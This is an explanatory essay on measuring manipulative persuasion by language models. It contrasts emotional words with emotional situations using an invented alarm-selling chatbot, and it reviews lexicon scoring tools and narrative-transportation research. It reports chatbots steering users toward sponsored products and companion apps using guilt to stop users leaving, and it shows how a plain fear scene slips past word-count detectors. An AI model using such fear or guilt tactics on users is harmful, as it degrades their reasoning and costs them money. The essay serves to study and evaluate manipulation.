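# Measuring manipulative persuasion by language models beyond emotional words

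## Emotion in words and emotion in situations

Persuasion is influence through communication that aims to change what someone believes or does. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, can persuade people, and AI developers have begun to test them for manipulation, which is persuasion that works by getting around or weakening the target's ability to reason. One way to manipulate people is through emotion, so an evaluator who wants to know how manipulative a model is will want a way to measure how much emotion its messages carry.

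Counting emotional words is the easiest way to measure emotion in a text, but it captures only part of it. Psychologists use "affect" as a general term for feeling. Lexical affect is emotion carried by a text's words, such as "terrifying" or "heartbroken". Situational affect is emotion a reader feels because of the events a text describes, whatever words describe them. A message can have a lot of lexical affect and almost no situational affect, or the reverse.

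### One message in four versions

Suppose a company sells home alarms through a chatbot. Its Premier plan costs $90 a month on a three-year contract, while competitors charge $30 for an equivalent service. A woman who has mentioned her young daughter asks the chatbot whether she needs an alarm, and the company has instructed the chatbot to sell her the Premier plan. The versions of the chatbot's reply differ only in their openings, and each ends with the same claim and advice: "With the Premier plan, our staff send someone when an outside door opens at night. I suggest that you sign up."

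| Version | Opening |
|---|---|
| Bare message: no scene, no emotional words | Homes differ in the number of outside doors they have. Most have a front door and a back door, and some have a third door at the side or in the garage. |
| Emotional-word message: emotional words, no scene | Home security can be a terrifying subject. It can make a person frightened, it can make a person helpless, and it can go on being horribly hard to think about for years. |
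| Plain-scene message: a scene, no emotional words | Say that a man opens your back door one night. He walks through the kitchen, comes up the stairs and stops outside your daughter's room. Your phone is downstairs on the table. |
| Combined message: a scene and emotional words | Say that a terrifying man opens your back door one night. He walks through the kitchen, comes up the stairs and stops outside your frightened, helpless daughter's room. Horribly, your phone is downstairs on the table. |

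Including the closing sentences, the combined message has 57 words and each of the others has 53. The remarks about doors in the bare message are there for length and give no reason to buy anything. The emotional-word message and the combined message share the same four emotional words, "terrifying", "frightened", "helpless" and "horribly". Deleting those four words from the combined message leaves the plain-scene message. *Tears or Cheers?* (2026), a benchmark of how language models predict emotional responses across cultures, includes a working rule for this kind of edit, which is to delete every word and phrase that explicitly expresses emotion and leave plot, actions and events unchanged.

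The example is invented, but alarm sellers have long used this method. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2011) gave "Burglaries have occurred in your neighborhood," which also names no feeling, as an example of the scare tactics that dishonest alarm sellers use on the doorstep. The FTC's current consumer advice still warns of sellers who talk about a made-up rash of burglaries, and of "free" alarms that come with a long, expensive monitoring contract.

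A chatbot could plausibly do the selling. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent readers of e-books to choose a book from a real catalogue in which one title in five, picked at random, was "sponsored". Of those who used a search engine that ranked sponsored titles higher, 22.4% chose one, compared with 61.2% of those who talked to a language model instructed to promote them. When the chatbot displayed sponsored titles first but didn't promote them, 26.8% chose one, so active persuasion accounted for most of the increase. Fewer than one in four of the people targeted by this persuasion reported noticing any bias. However, an e-book is a much smaller commitment than a three-year contract.

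### How a plain scene can move a reader

No word in the plain-scene message names a feeling, but a parent who reads it is still likely to feel an emotion. Psychologists usually explain this through appraisal, in which a person evaluates an event, for example as sudden, harmful to them or beyond their control, and an emotion follows from that evaluation. In the message, a stranger outside the daughter's room is a danger to someone the reader loves, and the phone on the table puts help out of reach. The reader can infer the danger and the lack of help from the events alone, and adding the word "terrifying" would not change either.

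*The Functional Role of the Periphery in Emotional Language Comprehension* (Havas and Matheson, 2013) describes an experiment that recorded people's facial muscles as they read happy, sad and angry sentences. The sentences made little or no reference to emotions; one was "The pushy telemarketer won't let you return to dinner." The frowning muscle was more active during sad and angry sentences, and the smiling muscles were more active during happy ones. The difference appeared within a second of the sentence appearing, although people took several seconds to read it. In a companion experiment, patients read the same kinds of sentences before a cosmetic injection of botox into the frowning muscle and again two weeks later. With the muscle paralysed, they read angry and sad sentences more slowly, but their speed on happy sentences did not change. A word like "pushy" is hardly neutral, so these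 sentences were less plain than the alarm scene, and a frown is not the same as fear. Still, the readers' bodies were reacting to what happened in the sentences.

Readers also infer what a character feels when the text does not say. *Assessing the automaticity of moral processing* describes experiments on this by Gernsbacher and colleagues. In one story, a woman on her weekly visit to a nursing home learns that a resident has died. The story names no emotion until the last sentence, which describes her as either sad or joyful. Readers took longer to read that sentence when the emotion did not fit the situation, which indicates that they had already inferred how she felt. According to *Effects of Valence and Emotional Intensity on the Comprehension and Memorization of Texts*, this held even when the wrong emotion was as unpleasant as the right one, so readers had inferred more than that the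 character felt bad.

Bommana, Saim and Jiang (2026) built a much larger set of plain scenes in *Chiaroscuro for Emotions*. Each of the 1,000 scenes is a single sentence in which one event pleases one person and upsets another. They barred about seventy words and phrases, covering emotion adjectives, facial expressions such as smiles and glares, and stock bodily signs such as a tight jaw. The plain-scene message contains none of these. Two people labelled the scenes independently, and their agreement averaged 0.827 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. There were only two annotators, and their choice was easier because every scene held exactly one pleasant and one unpleasant emotion. Even so, agreement at that level means that people could identify the emotions from the situations themselves. Ready-made emotion classifiers scored near chance on the same scenes.

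Recognising that a character is afraid is different from being afraid, and the nursing-home and two-person scenes bear only on the first. The alarm scene comes closer to the second by casting the reader as the character. None of these experiments tested whether the character's fear leads anyone to buy an alarm.

### Manipulative process and harmful outcome

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), written largely by researchers from Google DeepMind, offers a starting point for deciding whether the plain-scene message would be manipulation. It defines two kinds of output, both likely to shape, reinforce or change what users believe, prefer or do. Rationally persuasive output does this with relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulative output does it by exploiting cognitive biases and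 mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade the autonomy, quality or integrity of the user's decision-making. Deception, which instils false beliefs, is a special case of manipulation. Coercion is not a form of persuasion, because the target cannot realistically resist it.

Neither definition mentions emotion. El-Sayed and colleagues hold that good reasoning includes relevant emotional information, and fear of burglars can be a sound reason to buy a lock. They do list stirring negative emotions as a manipulative strategy, but their main example is fearmongering, which they define as exaggerating or fabricating dangers. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, adopt this in their definition of an appeal to fear as stimulating "excessive negative emotions" by exaggerating real dangers or fabricating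 new ones. Applying that definition requires comparing the message with the actual danger. The same plain-scene message may be a fair warning on a street with three break-ins last month and fearmongering on a street with none for ten years, so a list of words could not distinguish the two cases.

The 2026 paper describes manipulation as *deliberately* circumventing a person's capacity to reason, whereas its 2024 predecessor defines it by an output's likely effect. The 2024 definition is easier to apply to a chatbot, because a chatbot's intentions, if it has any, are hard to inspect.

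Both papers separate harm done by the process of persuasion from harm in its outcome. They hold that manipulation always involves process harm, because it fails to respect the target's ability to deliberate, while outcome harm depends on what happens next. If the chatbot invents a string of burglaries and the woman believes it but decides she cannot afford the plan, the process was harmful although she has lost no money. If the invented burglaries lead her to buy a cheap alarm that later stops a real intruder, she is better off, but the chatbot still manipulated her. Rational persuasion can also cause outcome harm without process harm. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of someone persuaded by good arguments to feed a child a nutritious meal, with no way of knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. Similarly, the woman might sign because of accurate burglary figures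 and an honest price comparison, a week before her landlord fits an alarm for the whole building, and be left paying for a plan she may no longer need.

Short summaries can easily obscure the distinction between process and outcome. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's public announcement of the later study, contrasts a model that gives facts and improves someone's health with a model that uses fear and damages it. In both examples, the process and the outcome are either both good or both bad. An evaluator needs separate concepts for mixed cases, such as a model that uses fear and improves someone's health.

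Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Researchers cannot ethically inflict such harm on volunteers to measure it, so Akbulut and colleagues use stand-ins. They measure process harm by the cue rate, which is the share of a model's responses that contain a listed manipulative tactic. They measure outcome harm by the persuasive effect, which is the change in belief or behaviour relative to a comparison group. They acknowledge that the persuasive effect is a loose stand-in because it counts every change, including those produced by facts presented honestly.

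### The text, the reader's state and the change

An evaluator of the alarm messages could measure the text by counting its emotional words and checking whether it contains a scene and whether its statements about burglary are true. The evaluator could also measure the reader's state, such as how afraid the woman feels or how clearly she pictures the man on the stairs. A third option is to measure change, by checking whether she now values the plan more than similar people who read the bare message, or whether she signs.

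Persuasion researchers have often confused the features of a message with the reactions it produces in readers. O'Keefe (2003), in *Message Properties, Mediating States, and Manipulation Checks*, illustrates the difference with an experiment on message length. If one message has more words than another, it is longer even if participants don't notice. The same distinction is harder to see with fear. Many studies defined a strong fear appeal as a message that arouses more fear than a weak one. On that definition, the finding that strong fear appeals persuade means only that messages which frighten people also tend to persuade them. It doesn't show which features cause the fear, which is what someone writing or detecting such messages needs to know. O'Keefe proposes defining the message by its own features and treating fear as a state that may or may not link the message to its effect. Researchers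 then have to analyze that link separately, but he found that experimenters studying guilt appeals commonly measured both guilt and persuasion without reporting how the two were related.

His argument applies to the two kinds of affect. Lexical affect is a property of the text, whereas situational affect exists only once somebody reads it. An author or a program can add or remove a scene, but not the reader's response to it. The four alarm messages therefore differ in whether they contain a scene and whether they contain emotional words, not in how frightening they are supposed to be. How frightening each one is has to be measured from readers' responses.

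*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) uses all three kinds of measurement to study how popular companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with a chatbot, reply when a user says goodbye. The researchers first analysed the text of replies to 1,200 farewells and found that 37% used one of six tactics, such as guilt or a hint that the user was about to miss something. A language model played the user in these conversations, so the figure describes the apps' behaviour, not the experience of actual customers. The researchers then tested the tactics on 3,300 US adults in controlled chats. Engagement after the goodbye rose by up to 14 times, driven by curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment. Without measuring the participants' state of mind, the researchers could have mistaken longer conversations for a sign of satisfaction.

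What evaluators of language models can find depends on what they measure. Text is the easiest thing to score because a developer can do it before release without exposing anyone to the output, and much of the field measures nothing else. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), which tracked belief change in 1,035 people, judges that most manipulation benchmarks remain disconnected from real human behaviour. A text score can miss the plain-scene message. Even a correct label does not show that the message moved anyone, and Akbulut and colleagues found that the cue rate did not consistently predict the persuasive effect. Measuring only the change in people does not show how the model produced it. The 61.2% in the bookshop experiment shows that the models steered people, but honest enthusiasm and false claims could both produce such a number. If a woman reads the plain-scene message and signs the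 contract, fear may have stopped her from comparing prices, or the scene may have reminded her that her back door does not lock. The text and the signature are the same in both cases, so an evaluator who wants to tell them apart has to find out what happened while she was reading.

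## How word-counting tools score emotion, and what they miss

An emotion lexicon is a list of words with emotion labels or scores. A program looks up each word of a text in the lexicon and combines the matches into a number. Three of the best-known tools are LIWC, the NRC lexicons and VADER. They differ mainly in whether they count words or add up scores, and in whether they adjust for neighbouring words.

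### From text to number

The simplest word-counting tool is LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, pronounced "Luke"). Its dictionary assigns each word to one or more categories, such as positive emotion, anger or affiliation. For each category, the program counts the matching words in a text and divides by the total number of words. In an example from LIWC's *How It Works*, a 1,000-word speech with 50 positive-emotion words scores 5.0%. The score ignores how strongly each word expresses emotion. Hutto and Gilbert point out in *VADER* (2014), which introduced a rival tool of the same name, that LIWC counts "exceptional" and "okay" as one positive word each.

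The NRC lexicons come from Canada's National Research Council. Saif Mohammad and Peter Turney created the NRC Emotion Lexicon, which marks words yes or no for eight emotions, including fear, and for positive and negative tone. It contains 14,182 English words, according to the bachelor's thesis *Semi-supervised emotion lexicon expansion with label propagation and specialized word embeddings* (Giulianelli, 2017). Mohammad alone created a companion list that gives words graded scores for valence (how pleasant), arousal (how active) and dominance (how much in control). In his advice on using the lexicons, *Practical and Ethical Considerations in the Effective use of Emotion and Sentiment*, Mohammad (2020) suggests reporting either the percentage of words that have a given label or the average of the graded scores.

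Mohammad asked the crowd workers who labelled the words how speakers of the language perceive each word, not what emotion it evoked in the workers themselves, which made their answers agree more closely. An entry that links a word to fear therefore records that English speakers are thought to associate the word with fear, not that anyone felt afraid on reading it.

VADER adds rules about neighbouring words. Its authors publish the paper, and Hutto, Klein and colleagues, in *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*, give the exact arithmetic of a widely used version:

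1. Look up each word's score. Ten people rated every entry from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive), and the list has just over 7,500 entries. "Good" scores 1.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" −2.5.
2. Adjust for the words nearby. "Extremely" directly before an emotional word pushes its score 0.293 further from zero, and "slightly" pulls it back by the same amount. A negation such as "not" among the three preceding words multiplies the score by −0.74. If the text contains "but", scores before it shrink by half and scores after it grow by half.
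3. Add the scores, with a small bonus for exclamation marks. Call the total *s*.
4. Convert the total to *s*/√(*s*² + 15), which always lies between −1 and 1.

So "good" gives 1.9/√(1.9² + 15), or 0.44. "Extremely good" has a total of 2.193 and scores 0.49, while "not good" has a total of −1.406 and scores −0.34. The size of the adjustment for words like "extremely" comes from an experiment in which 30 people rated tweets alongside slightly altered copies of them.

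Labeling a text as positive, negative or neutral also requires choosing cutoffs for the score. Hutto and Gilbert call a text neutral if it scores between −0.05 and 0.05, but *About the Scoring*, a page of vaderSentiment's documentation, puts the limits at −0.5 and 0.5. "Not good" is negative under the first cutoffs and neutral under the second.

### The alarm messages, scored by hand

A list of four words shows how these methods treat the alarm messages. "Terrifying" and "horribly" score −3 each, "frightened" and "helpless" score −2 each, and all four belong to a negative-emotion category. I invented these scores for the example, so the results in the table are only illustrative. None of VADER's adjustments applies to these sentences, so *s* is the sum of the word scores.

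| Message | Matches | Share of words (LIWC's method) | Sum *s* | Final score (VADER's method) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | 0 of 53 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Emotional-word | 4 of 53 | 7.5% | −10 | −0.93 |
| Plain-scene | 0 of 53 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Combined | 4 of 57 | 7.0% | −10 | −0.93 |

The description of the man outside the daughter's room gets the same score as the remarks about garage doors. Adding it to a message that already has emotional words doesn't raise the score, and LIWC's method lowers it slightly because the combined message is four words longer. An evaluator who relied on these scores would flag the vague remarks about home security but not the description of the intruder.

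A real lexicon has thousands of entries and may score ordinary words such as "security", "hard" or "daughter", so its results would be somewhat different. But "daughter" would add the same amount whether the message described her asleep in an empty house or showing a friend her room. Real lexicons also miss some emotional words. Giulianelli found that the NRC Emotion Lexicon lacked "terrifying", and without that word the emotional-word message's score drops from 7.5% to 5.7%.

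### Five ways to go wrong

The plain-scene message is an example of the first failure, an emotional event told without an emotional word. In *Emotion Detection from Text*, Shivhare and Khethawat (2012) give the example "I passed my qualify exam today", which expresses the same joy with or without "Hooray!", but a program whose only keyword for joy is "hooray" detects it in just one version. *Sentiment Analysis*, a survey of the field by Mohammad (2020), includes "Another Monday, and another week working my tail off", which is plainly a complaint although no word in it is overtly negative. Adding words to the lexicon would not solve the problem. To detect the alarm scene, it would need negative scores for "stairs", "room" and "phone", and an estate agent's brochure would then score as negative too.

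Topic words cause the opposite error. Lexicons record associations, so "death" counts towards sadness whether or not anyone is mourning. Take the sentence "Our policy covers death, accident, theft and fire." If a lexicon marks those four nouns as negative, half of the sentence's words are negative, compared with 7.5% of the emotional-word message, yet most people could read it without feeling anything. It is also unclear whose emotion the score is supposed to describe. In Mohammad's example, a speaker says that the war in Syria has created a refugee crisis. The event is terrible, but the speaker may be a newsreader only reporting it. He notes that most research tries to detect the speaker's feelings, and that researchers have seldom tried to model the listener's.

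Word counts also don't capture who did what to whom. "The burglar frightened your daughter" and "Your daughter frightened the burglar" contain the same words, so all three tools give them the same score, even though the first would upset a parent more.

Word order matters in other ways, and VADER handles some of them. It scores "The food here is great, but the service is horrible" at −0.49. If the horrible service comes first and the great food second, the score rises to 0.66, while a plain word count stays the same. VADER's rule relies on the word "but", and there is no such rule for the order of events. "The alarm rang before the man reached the stairs" describes a lucky escape, while "The man reached the stairs before the alarm rang" uses the same words to describe something worse.

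Finally, the meaning of a word depends on its context. "Hug" expresses affection when Mary hugs her daughter, but not when a pipeline hugs the state border, and a baseball player who predicts "a monster year" is being optimistic. Giulianelli found that the NRC Emotion Lexicon tags "beating" and "poverty" with anger, disgust, fear and sadness, so the hopeful headline "Beating poverty in a small way" is scored for those emotions. Rules for handling negation can also fail. Hutto and Gilbert report that checking the three preceding words catches nearly 90% of the cases in which a negation reverses the meaning. That check misses "Not one of our customers has had a terrifying night" because "not" is too far from "terrifying". With the invented score of −3 for "terrifying", this reassuring sentence gets −0.61. Some of the relevant context is not in the text at all, such as the local burglary figures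 needed to tell a fair warning from fearmongering.

Mohammad advises users of these tools to make claims about wording, such as "the use of anger words grew by 20%", rather than claims that anger grew by 20%. He prefers comparisons over single figures, and he tells users not to draw inferences about one sentence or utterance from the emotions associated with its words. Under this advice, an evaluator could fairly report that one model used more fear words than another across thousands of replies. But a single chatbot reply is often only a few sentences long, so the evaluator could not use the count to decide whether that reply was frightening.

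### The Persuasion Index

*Persuasion Index* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a broader tool, meant to measure persuasive language in general. The tool scores English text on 15 dimensions, grouped under Aristotle's three kinds of appeal. Five concern reasoning, such as evidence and acknowledging an opponent's view. Four concern the speaker's credibility, such as authority and politeness. The other six concern emotion and social pressure: sentiment, impact, engagement, reciprocity, scarcity and urgency, and propaganda. The 15 dimensions contain 55 sub-features, each with its own detector. Most detectors are word lists or simple rules, and the sentiment dimension uses LIWC categories, NRC scores and VADER's final score.

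Some detectors only record whether a cue is present. The others convert a count into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 − e^(−*kr*), where *r* is the number of matches per 100 tokens (roughly, words) and *k* is 0.5. Two matches per 100 tokens score about 0.63, four score 0.86 and eight score 0.98, so each additional match adds less to the score. A dimension's score is the average of its sub-features' scores.

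With the four-word list, a detector of this kind would give the emotional-word message 0.98, the combined message 0.97 and the other two zero. The sentiment dimension therefore misses the same things as the tools that supply it. The engagement dimension is meant to capture narrative transportation, a reader's absorption in a story. Its detectors count first- and second-person pronouns, other personal pronouns (as a sign of characters), past-tense verbs, words about seeing, prompts such as "imagine" or "picture", and question marks.

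This dimension would pick up the plain-scene message because of its second-person words, not because of the danger it describes. "You" and "your" appear four times in that message, or 7.5 times per 100 words, and it scores 0.98 on the second-person detector. The bare message uses them once and scores 0.61. "Your bill is in your account under your name" would score even higher than the message about the intruder. The plain-scene message also uses "Say that" to introduce something for the reader to picture, which a list built around "imagine" and "visualize" could easily miss.

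Gong and colleagues describe transportation as a state of the audience, not a property of the message, and their results support this. They tested the index on four sets of arguments. In all four, arguments with higher engagement scores were less persuasive, although in two sets the relationship was too weak to distinguish from zero. They suggest that pronouns and questions may be weak proxies for what happens in a reader's mind, but do not conclude that stories fail to persuade.

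Their validation shows that the index usually measures the language it is meant to measure. An annotator who could not see the scores was given pairs of high- and low-scoring texts and chose which text in each pair showed more of the relevant quality. The choice matched the index in 249 of 289 pairs, or 86.2%. Agreement was perfect for sentiment, 85% for engagement and only 65% for specificity. However, pairs with high and low scores are an easy test, and the word lists looked less reliable in a second one. When the researchers split each list in half and scored the same texts with both halves, the average levels of the sub-features correlated at 0.90. But for 28 of the 30 individual sub-features, the two halves correlated below 0.35 across texts, and for threat severity the correlation was 0.08. Halving a short list of rare words is bound to lower agreement, but a correlation that low means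 a text's score depends heavily on which threatening words happen to be on the list.

Predicting persuasion is harder than recognising a style. On pairs of arguments from web debates, a simple statistical model using all 55 sub-features matched crowd workers' choice of the more convincing argument 77.5% of the time. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, matched it 85.5% of the time with a minimal prompt. Accuracy fell to 59.0% on ratings of argument quality and to 58.5% on replies from a Reddit forum where users say whether someone has changed their view.

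The remaining dataset, from the AI company Anthropic, comes closest to measuring persuasion itself, because it records people's agreement with a claim before and after they read an argument written by a person or a model. The index was right 53.3% of the time. Only about a third of the cases counted as persuaded, so a program that always answered "not persuaded" would have been right about 67% of the time. The researchers had weighted their model to find the persuaded minority, which lowers overall accuracy, but it still did not find them well. Only 36% of the cases it labelled persuaded actually were.

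The sentiment scores follow a similar pattern. Emotional language was associated with success in the two datasets where people judged how convincing or how good an argument was, but there was no detectable association in the two that measured whether people changed their views. The datasets also differ in topic and style, so this contrast is only suggestive. Still, it is a reason to measure directly whether readers changed their minds, rather than infer it from a text's emotional vocabulary or even from how persuasive readers find it.

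### What word counts are good for

Lexicons do have advantages. They are transparent, since anyone can trace a score to particular words and delete an entry that is wrong. Mohammad advises users to look for such errors among the most frequent words in their data, and warns that some lexicons contain prejudice, such as low pleasantness scores for certain demographic groups. Lexicons are also fast. In 2014, VADER took a fraction of a second on a laptop to process a body of text that took more complex programs minutes or hours. Their scores are also repeatable. Gong and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5.4-mini, to help expand their word lists, but the finished index makes no calls to a generative model, so the same text gets the same score each time.

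Word-counting tools can also be accurate on suitable material. Hutto and Gilbert had 20 people rate the sentiment of each of about 4,200 tweets and took the average as the correct answer. VADER's scores correlated with that average at 0.881, compared with 0.888 for an individual rater's. People tend to signal their feelings openly on social media, with slang, emoticons and capital letters, all of which VADER covers. A salesperson who wants to frighten a customer covertly has reason to avoid such signals.

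Researchers can also use the index to compare arguments by people and by language models on a common scale, as Gong and colleagues propose. A difference in scores would show that the two write differently, but not that this difference explains why either is persuasive.

A lexicon is perhaps most useful for preparing an experiment. Gong and colleagues suggest using their index to confirm that two versions of a message differ only in the intended respect. This is a sensible check for a property of the text, and it requires no readers. For this purpose, an experimenter wants the bare message and the plain-scene message to both score zero, as they do. If parents who read about the man on the stairs become more afraid than parents who read about garage doors, emotional vocabulary cannot be the reason.

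## How stories and vivid detail persuade

The plain-scene alarm message is a very short story. Green and Appel (2024), in *Narrative Transportation*, define a narrative as a connected series of events and adopt a list of three key elements: characters, events that unfold over time, and links of cause and effect. The scene with the man on the stairs has all three, while the remarks about garage doors have none. Researchers call the degree to which a text has these features its narrativity.

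The message is also full of concrete detail, such as the kitchen and the phone on the table. If it sells more alarms than the bare message, that could be because readers follow the story or because they can picture the details. Psychologists have mostly studied the two separately, and the evidence that stories persuade is stronger than the evidence that vivid detail does.

### Absorption instead of argument

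The best-known account of how stories persuade is transportation theory. Its central metaphor comes from the psychologist Richard Gerrig, who in 1993 compared a reader to a traveller who goes to the world of the story, loses access to parts of the world left behind, and returns somewhat changed. Green and Brock (2000) developed this into a testable theory in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*. They define narrative transportation as a state in which attention, mental imagery and feeling all focus on the events of a story.

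They expect this state to change beliefs in several ways. A transported reader argues back less, because objecting would mean stopping to analyse a story that has the reader's full attention. A mother picturing a man outside her daughter's room is not, at that moment, asking how often burglars enter occupied houses. The events may also feel like something that happened to her, and direct experience strongly shapes attitudes. If the story has other characters, she may grow attached to them and give their experiences and opinions more weight. Stories also tend to imply their conclusions, which gives a reader fewer claims to object to.

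Before 2000, persuasion research dealt mainly with arguments. In one leading theory, the elaboration likelihood model of Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, people who think hard about a message judge it by the quality of its arguments, while others rely on cues such as the speaker's expertise. Thinking hard about an argument means comparing it with what one already knows. A customer who thought hard about the claim "our staff send someone when an outside door opens at night" would ask how soon that person arrives and what other companies charge. Green and Brock call this thinking divergent, because it leads away from the message, whereas transportation is convergent. On their account, a story could persuade someone who never examines the seller's claim.

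Readers absorbed in a story do not seem to leave the real world behind completely. According to Green and Appel, attention rises and falls during a story and is most focused at suspenseful moments, and one study found that people who were more transported also thought more about themselves and the real world. Memories that fit a story reinforce its message, while memories that contradict it can make the reader critical and interrupt the absorption. The alarm scene may therefore move a woman who has been burgled more than one who has only had a false alarm.

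### The murder at the mall

Green and Brock ran four experiments with university students. The first three used "Murder at the Mall", a nine-page true story adapted from a bestselling book about how people die. A little girl called Katie goes to a shopping mall with her older sister Joan, and a psychiatric patient stabs Katie to death. The students then answered questions about beliefs that the story implies but never states, such as how often stabbings happen, whether psychiatric patients should be allowed out unsupervised, and whether the world is just. They also completed a questionnaire, scored from 15 to 105, about how absorbed they had been in the story.

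In the first experiment, with 97 students, the researchers compared the more absorbed half with the less absorbed half. The more absorbed students thought violence was more common, scoring 11.35 compared with 10.26 on an index of two eight-option questions. They also rated Katie more warmly. They were more in favour of restricting psychiatric patients, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. The two halves did not differ reliably in their views on whether the world is just.

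The researchers had only measured absorption, so students who already believed that the world is violent might have found the story more gripping. To check this, Green and Brock recorded the beliefs of another 50 students five to nine weeks before the students read the story. Earlier beliefs did not predict absorption, but absorption predicted how far beliefs about psychiatric patients and justice had changed. This makes it less likely that prior beliefs caused the absorption, but it does not rule out a third factor, such as a general tendency to respond strongly to whatever one reads.

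The second experiment gave 69 students different reading instructions to try to vary how absorbed they became in the story. The first group had to imagine being Joan, as an actor preparing for the role might. The second simply had to pay attention, and the third had to look for words too difficult for a fourth-grade reader (about nine years old). Average absorption was 73.9 in the first group, 70.7 in the second and 65.0 in the third, but these differences were not statistically significant. Several students in the third group commented that they had got caught up in the story and been unable to do their task.

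The instructions were largely ineffective, so Green and Brock again compared readers by how absorbed they happened to be. More absorbed students agreed more strongly that "crime doesn't pay", but no other belief differed reliably. The difference was clearer in a new task, in which students went back through the story after answering the other questions and circled its "false notes", meaning anything that contradicted a fact or did not make sense. On average, the more absorbed half circled 4.1 passages and the less absorbed half circled 10.5.

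Transported readers may have circled fewer false notes because they argue back less, or because noticing false notes stops people from becoming absorbed. The students did the circling after reading, so it does not show what they objected to while reading. Students who said they enjoyed effortful thinking, a trait that helps predict who will weigh up arguments, circled no more false notes than other students, which suggests that absorption differs from ordinary mental laziness.

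The third experiment had 274 students and kept only the instructions to act and to pay attention. Which instruction students received made no difference to how absorbed they were. The more absorbed half of this larger sample held beliefs about violence, justice and crime that were more consistent with the story, but their beliefs about psychiatric patients did not reliably differ from those of the other half. The differences were small, at 11.56 compared with 10.78 on the violence index. Some of the measures were crude. Answers to the two questions about a just world were barely related to each other, and the researchers counted both "the world is unjust" and "crime doesn't pay" as lessons of the story, although the second could easily be taken as a sign that justice is done.

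### Changing how absorbed readers are

Only the fourth experiment succeeded in deliberately changing absorption. It used a milder story, "Two Were Left", in which a boy and his dog are stranded on an iceberg without food. The boy makes a knife but cannot bring himself to kill the dog, the dog does not attack him, and a pilot rescues them after seeing the sun glint on the discarded knife. Students read the story either normally or while looking for difficult words, and this time they had to confirm beforehand that they understood their task. Average absorption was 59.0 for students looking for difficult words and 63.8 for those reading normally.

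The groups' beliefs about loyalty and friendship also differed. On a seven-point scale, students who had not read the story averaged 4.50, those who read it normally averaged 4.86, and those who hunted for words in it averaged 4.65. Hunting for words removed more than half of the story's persuasive effect. The paper gives the sample as 258, although the groups it describes add up to 300.

This is better evidence that absorption causes belief change, but looking for difficult words may have affected more than absorption, since readers who did this also remembered slightly less of the story. When Green and Brock adjusted for scores on the memory test, the difference in beliefs was no longer statistically significant, but it was still significant when they adjusted for a second measure of comprehension.

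Few later studies have filled the gap. *Empowering Stories* (Isberner, Richter and colleagues, 2018) describes causal evidence as sparse, because many attempts to change transportation either fail or change it without changing beliefs. In its own experiment, 56 people watched the same short film about a man born without arms or legs who becomes a circus star, half after reading a glowing review and half after reading a bad one. Those who had read the good review were more absorbed, at 6.0 compared with 5.4 on a seven-point scale. Their belief that they controlled events in their own lives rose by 0.28 points on a six-point scale, compared with 0.06 in the other group.

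However, a second, very similar belief, confidence in one's ability to cope with difficulties, rose by about the same tiny amount in both groups. The researchers suspect that the four answer options used to measure it were too coarse to detect a small change. They may be right, but an effect on one of two beliefs in a sample of 56 is weak evidence for a theory about stories in general.

### Identification with characters

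The good review also increased identification, from 4.6 to 5.5 on a seven-point scale. Identification means temporarily taking on a character's perspective and goals, and feeling what that character would feel. It differs from transportation because it concerns one character instead of the whole story. Someone could be gripped by "Murder at the Mall" without taking Joan's perspective. The two tend to occur together, though. Their correlation was 0.76 (1 would be perfect) in the experiment with the film reviews, so Isberner and colleagues could not say which of them had changed people's beliefs.

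Green and Brock found that more absorbed readers liked both Katie and Joan more, but liking the characters statistically accounted for the link between absorption and belief for only one belief, that crime doesn't pay.

Identification may matter most when a story takes sides. *These Are Just Stories, Mulder* (Nera, Pantazi and Klein, 2018) describes an experiment by Igartua and Barrios with *Camino*, a film about a girl with cancer whose family's religious principles interfere with her treatment. People who had just watched the film had more negative attitudes to religion than people who answered the questions before watching it, and how strongly they identified with the main character helped to explain the difference. When characters disagree, viewers can choose whom to identify with. Nera and colleagues showed people an episode of *The X-Files* in which two investigators uncover a global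 conspiracy. Viewers already inclined towards conspiracy theories were more likely to identify with Mulder, who believes in them, while less inclined viewers were more likely to identify with the sceptical Scully.

The alarm scene takes less imagination because its main character is "you" and the child in danger is the reader's own. A mother reading it does not have to adopt anyone else's goals to care what happens.

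### Fact, fiction and plausibility

Telling students that a story was invented made no overall difference to their absorption or beliefs in Green and Brock's first three experiments. The researchers told some students that "Murder at the Mall" came from a newspaper and others that it was a short story from a magazine. In the third experiment, they told another group that it was a doctor's dream.

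In each of these experiments, about a third of the students could not say correctly whether the story was supposed to be true, so many of them may have ignored the label. Among those who remembered it, a few inconsistent differences appeared. Readers of "fiction" thought violence more likely in the first experiment, and readers of "fact" were stricter about psychiatric patients in the second. The fourth experiment was a better test because the students had to circle "fiction" or "nonfiction" before they began. More than nine in ten still remembered the label correctly afterwards, and it again made no difference.

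These experiments are relevant to any chatbot that tells stories. The alarm scene begins with "Say that", so it openly presents the intruder as imaginary. A fact-checker would find nothing false in it, but if labeling a story as fiction matters as little as the experiments suggest, knowing that the intruder does not exist may not protect the reader much.

A story can still fail because its events are hard to believe. Nera and colleagues tested whether watching *The X-Files* makes people more inclined to believe in conspiracies. In their first study, 78 Belgians watched a full 44-minute episode and answered questions about secret elites, hidden military technology and government assassinations, either before or after watching. Those who answered afterwards agreed slightly less with these ideas, but the difference could easily be due to chance. A second study, in which 166 people in Britain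 watched the last eight minutes, found no difference. The combined results were about 20 times more likely if the episode had no effect than if it increased conspiracy beliefs.

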